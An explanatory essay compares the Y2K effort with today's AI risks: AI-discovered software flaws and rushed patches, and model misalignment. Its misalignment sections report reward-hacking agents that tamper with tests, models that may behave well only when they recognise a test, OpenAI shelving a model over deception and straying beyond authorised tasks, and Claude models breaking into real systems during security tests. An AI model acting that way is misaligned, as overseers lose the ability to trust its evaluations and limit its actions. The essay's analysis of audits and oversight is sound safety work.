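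Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, agrees that the world met the Y2K challenge but thinks talk of doomsday distracts from more ordinary dangers. Two-digit years became part of official American data standards because they saved money, and computers then spread into power, banking and telephone networks. Loeb suggests watching which AI shortcuts are becoming standard in the same networks now, since even people who avoid AI will depend on those networks. Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, reports a friend's theory that the uneventful New Year made people complacent about everything computers did afterwards. If so, heeding one warning can make people less likely to believe the next.

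### What worried economists in September 2026

Some economists set the question of extinction aside. Duncan Weldon wrote *AI Risks* (2026) for the Clark Center Forum, which polls academic economists. The column appeared on 25 September, after current and former Anthropic employees said they believed AI might wipe out the human race. Weldon noted that cynics could see why AI companies would talk up their technology before selling shares to the public, but he thought there were other AI risks that few people could safely ignore.

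Investors first worried that AI would not work well enough to repay its cost. Early in 2026 they worried that it worked too well, and shares in software companies fell. By September the concerns were overvaluation, spending concentrated in a few companies, and circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest about $800 billion that year. Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would rise from 1.8 per cent of American output in 2026 to 2.8 per cent in 2028, and noted that earlier technology booms had peaked at 2 to 5 per cent.

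That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the railway and internet booms left useful networks behind but ruined many investors. American technology shares peaked in March 2000, as the official Y2K effort wound down, and then lost more than three-quarters of their value. Unlike Y2K, the crash had no date known in advance. A company that depends on one AI developer therefore needs a plan for the developer's failure, even if it dismisses warnings about dangerous models. Bank regulators required similar plans for software suppliers in 1998.

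### Five features of Y2K

Y2K was manageable partly because of five features:

- **People understood the fault.** Loeb points out that it was next to impossible to predict what a particular system would do with a wrong date, but engineers knew what to look for.
- **The date was fixed.** Some programs failed early, but nobody could argue about when the main danger would arrive.
- **Owners could test a repair.** They set the clock forward and watched.
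- **Each owner gained by repairing its own systems.** Where that was not enough, business partners could add pressure. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the new dates.
- **The outcome was soon visible.** The Sheffield error took four months to surface, but everyone knew within days that the lights had stayed on.

By 1999, Y2K sceptics could point to falling forecasts of embedded-chip failures and to financial years that had begun without trouble. People who doubt the warnings about AI have no comparable test results. Those who warned about Y2K could also tell a manager what to repair, by what date, and how to check the repair, which people who warn about advanced AI often can't do.

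| Feature of Y2K | Software flaws found with AI | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| People understood the fault | Yes, once someone has found it | No |
| Fixed date | No, attackers choose it | No |
| Owners could test a repair | Usually, if they have time | Only in part |
| Each owner gained by its own repairs | Mostly | For everyday faults, less for rare disasters |
| Outcome soon visible | Sometimes | Not reliably |

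### Software flaws found with AI

Programs contain mistakes that let outsiders read data or take control, and programmers correct them with patches. AI models have become very good at finding these mistakes. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity specialist whom Thompson (2026) interviewed in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, said that people using AI were finding three times as many as a year earlier. Like the two-digit years behind Y2K, many of these mistakes had been present for years in systems with thousands of owners.

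The repair work also resembles Y2K, a comparison Pethokoukis drew in October (2026, *Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K Effort*). Bank of America hired 1,000 temporary security consultants to address flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). They joined 3,000 of the bank's own employees, and the chief executive put the third-quarter bill at "a couple hundred million dollars plus" (Neely, 2026, *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*). A year at that rate would cost more than General Motors' entire Y2K programme, though prices have roughly doubled since then. Neely warns that the figure includes work on money-laundering controls and that the bank may be clearing a one-off backlog.

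The largest difference from Y2K is timing. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Federal News Network reported that the US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies days to install the patches, whereas they had years to prepare for Y2K.

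By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks. Because of the prevention paradox, the lack of reports could mean either that quick patching worked or that the danger was small.

The Y2K deadline was fixed whatever programmers did, but attackers change their plans when defenders act. This makes publicity riskier. An engineer who published a list of equipment with date faults helped other owners and harmed nobody. A published patch also helps owners, but it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then look for machines that still lack the patch. In 1998 Congress tried to get companies to share what they knew about Y2K by reducing their liability. Software companies today have a good reason to keep a flaw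 secret until the patch is ready.

Patches often come too late. Perlroth said that attackers have been using a flaw for seven days on average by the time a company releases a patch. Customers used to install patches monthly, but now, as she put it, "we're on the attacker's schedule".

Hurried patches cause failures of their own. In the week of 16 November, several American banks had outages that kept customers from their money, and the National Security Agency's communications failed. Bank executives and the agency told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused these failures, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). The report relies on three unnamed sources, and a bank would probably rather admit to a botched repair than to a break-in. But Forlini (2026), in *A failure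 of implementation*, and Thompson reached the same conclusion. Thomas likewise attributes the worst failure of the Y2K weekend, the loss of American satellite intelligence, to a faulty Y2K repair.

A company therefore has to choose between patching quickly and testing properly. Suppose a break-in would cost it $50 million and an outage $2 million. An untested patch has a 10 per cent chance of causing an outage, and five days of testing would cut that to 2 per cent. Testing therefore saves an average of $160,000, which is 8 per cent of $2 million. If the chance of a break-in is one in a thousand each day, waiting five days costs an average of $250,000, and the company should patch at once. If the chance is one in ten thousand, waiting costs $25,000, and the company should test first. A programmer repairing a payroll system before the Y2K rollover could usually take an extra week to test without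 adding to the risk.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

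This is encouraging, and it gives companies a strong reason to keep inventories of their software. A company that doesn't know which of its servers run PHP cannot patch them in days. But a quiet month doesn't prove that a company is safe, since the hackers in Starwood's reservation system went unnoticed for years.

### Misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding results they like, and a model may learn something other than what they meant to teach. For example, an agent rewarded when its code passes tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Programmers could look for the Y2K flaw by searching old software for date fields, but nobody has a reliable way to search a model for unintended aims.

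The developer's own case for safety therefore rests on a series of judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the misalignment part is the most formal of the three. In that part, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It offers four lines of support, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

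Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has a hidden fault, and each piece of evidence divides those odds by three. Four independent pieces leave odds of 1 to 81, or about 1 per cent. If a shared blind spot makes all four worth no more than one, the odds are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges one possible blind spot, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would appear well-behaved. Y2K testers did not face this problem, because payroll programs did not behave better when they were being tested.

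In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

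If METR is right, the reassurance will gradually stop being valid as models improve. A bank in 1990 could truthfully say that its software handled dates correctly, and it also knew when that would stop being true.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, this time from models that speed up AI research. But METR thought the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its safety policy. It may have had good reasons for the change, as agencies did when they shortened their lists of critical systems in 1998. In both cases, outsiders need the old and new measures to judge progress.

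Safety tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision counts against the view that safety talk is only marketing, because OpenAI gave up or postponed sales. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

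A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. If it did better on the same tests, the developers might have removed the fault, or the model might have become better at passing the tests with the fault still there. Engineers working on Y2K could rule out the second explanation.

Bad outcomes can also stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It had missed a batch of records, and it found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR.

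Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although one Claude model was checking the work of others. The incidents are weak evidence about whether the models had bad aims, because the models had false information about where they were. They show that a developer can overlook a break-in by its own model, and that preparing for an outside check can uncover one.

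A developer's incentives to prevent misalignment are mixed. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so the developer gains by fixing everyday misbehaviour. But a rare disaster would mostly hurt other people, while a delay costs the developer sales and lets rivals get ahead. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) adds that nobody wanted two-digit years to break banking software, whereas millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful and more autonomous.

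### What a developer's board could require

An AI developer's directors have no fixed date like 1 January 2000 to plan back from, but the company decides when to release each model. The board can make each release a deadline for testing by refusing to approve it, or wide use of the model inside the company, until directors have seen the test results. OpenAI's decision in September is evidence that a company can do this and survive the delay.

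Directors could also usefully apply the SEC's gross test of 1998 to AI models by asking how much harm a model might do if its alignment training had failed, and then how much if the monitoring had failed too. For Anthropic's models of July 2026, METR's reasoning implies that the answer was still reassuring. Directors should then ask which new ability would change that answer and set a trigger for starting to prepare. If better monitoring takes six months to build and the ability could plausibly arrive in four, the work is already late, and the board has to decide whether to slow development until the monitoring is ready.

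Such triggers are useful only if managers can't quietly move them. A board could require a recorded vote of its members before any threshold changes, and review the latest model's results against both the old and new thresholds before voting. It could also ask for regular reports on detection failures, including how long each incident went unnoticed and who found it.

Directors also need information from people who do not report to the managers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026), the company has no veto over the analysis they publish.

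The public still sees only part of what METR sees. METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't apply to directors, so a board could insist on meeting the evaluators and reading the full version. This might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

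Outside pressure would still be weaker than it was on banks in 1998, because examiners could punish a bank, while METR can only publish its opinion. Investors may add some pressure. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that Anthropic had filed a registration with the SEC to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's reports to investors will fall under the same rules on known uncertainties that the SEC applied to Y2K.

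### What would show that a warning was false

Quiggin thinks people will never settle whether the Y2K effort was necessary, even though everyone saw what happened on 1 January 2000. Warnings about AI will be harder to judge, and some are so vague that nothing could disprove them. For example, "AI may one day destroy us" could still be true after any number of years without a disaster.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence even against a precise warning. Suppose an observer gives equal chances to two views, one that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and the other that it carries none. Ten years without a catastrophe would happen about 90 per cent of the time if the first view were right, and always if the second were. After those ten years, she should still give the first view a 47 per cent chance. If the risk grows as models improve, the early years are even weaker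 evidence.

The warning about software flaws is easier to test. If the flaws come from a backlog of old mistakes, models should find fewer as programmers fix them. Suppose a company fixes 200 flaws that a model found in one program, and a much stronger model searches the same code a year later. If it finds only five more, the backlog is nearly gone, but if it finds 150, the company should expect to keep paying for repairs. Insurers could also compare break-ins at firms that patch slowly and firms that patch quickly. If the slow firms suffer no more over several years, the warnings were exaggerated, at least for firms of that kind.

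The closest misalignment test to setting a computer's clock forward for Y2K is to train a model to have a hidden aim and give it to testers who do not know what the aim is. If testers found nearly every planted aim in each new generation of models, and found no such aims in ordinary models, fears of hidden misalignment would deserve much less weight. The test is imperfect because a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Repeated failures to find planted aims would give those fears more weight and give a board good reason to delay a release.

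Because OpenAI acted, nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in customers' hands. The company could still publish which tests the model failed and how its successor did on them, so that outsiders could at least judge whether its decision was reasonable given what it knew at the time.
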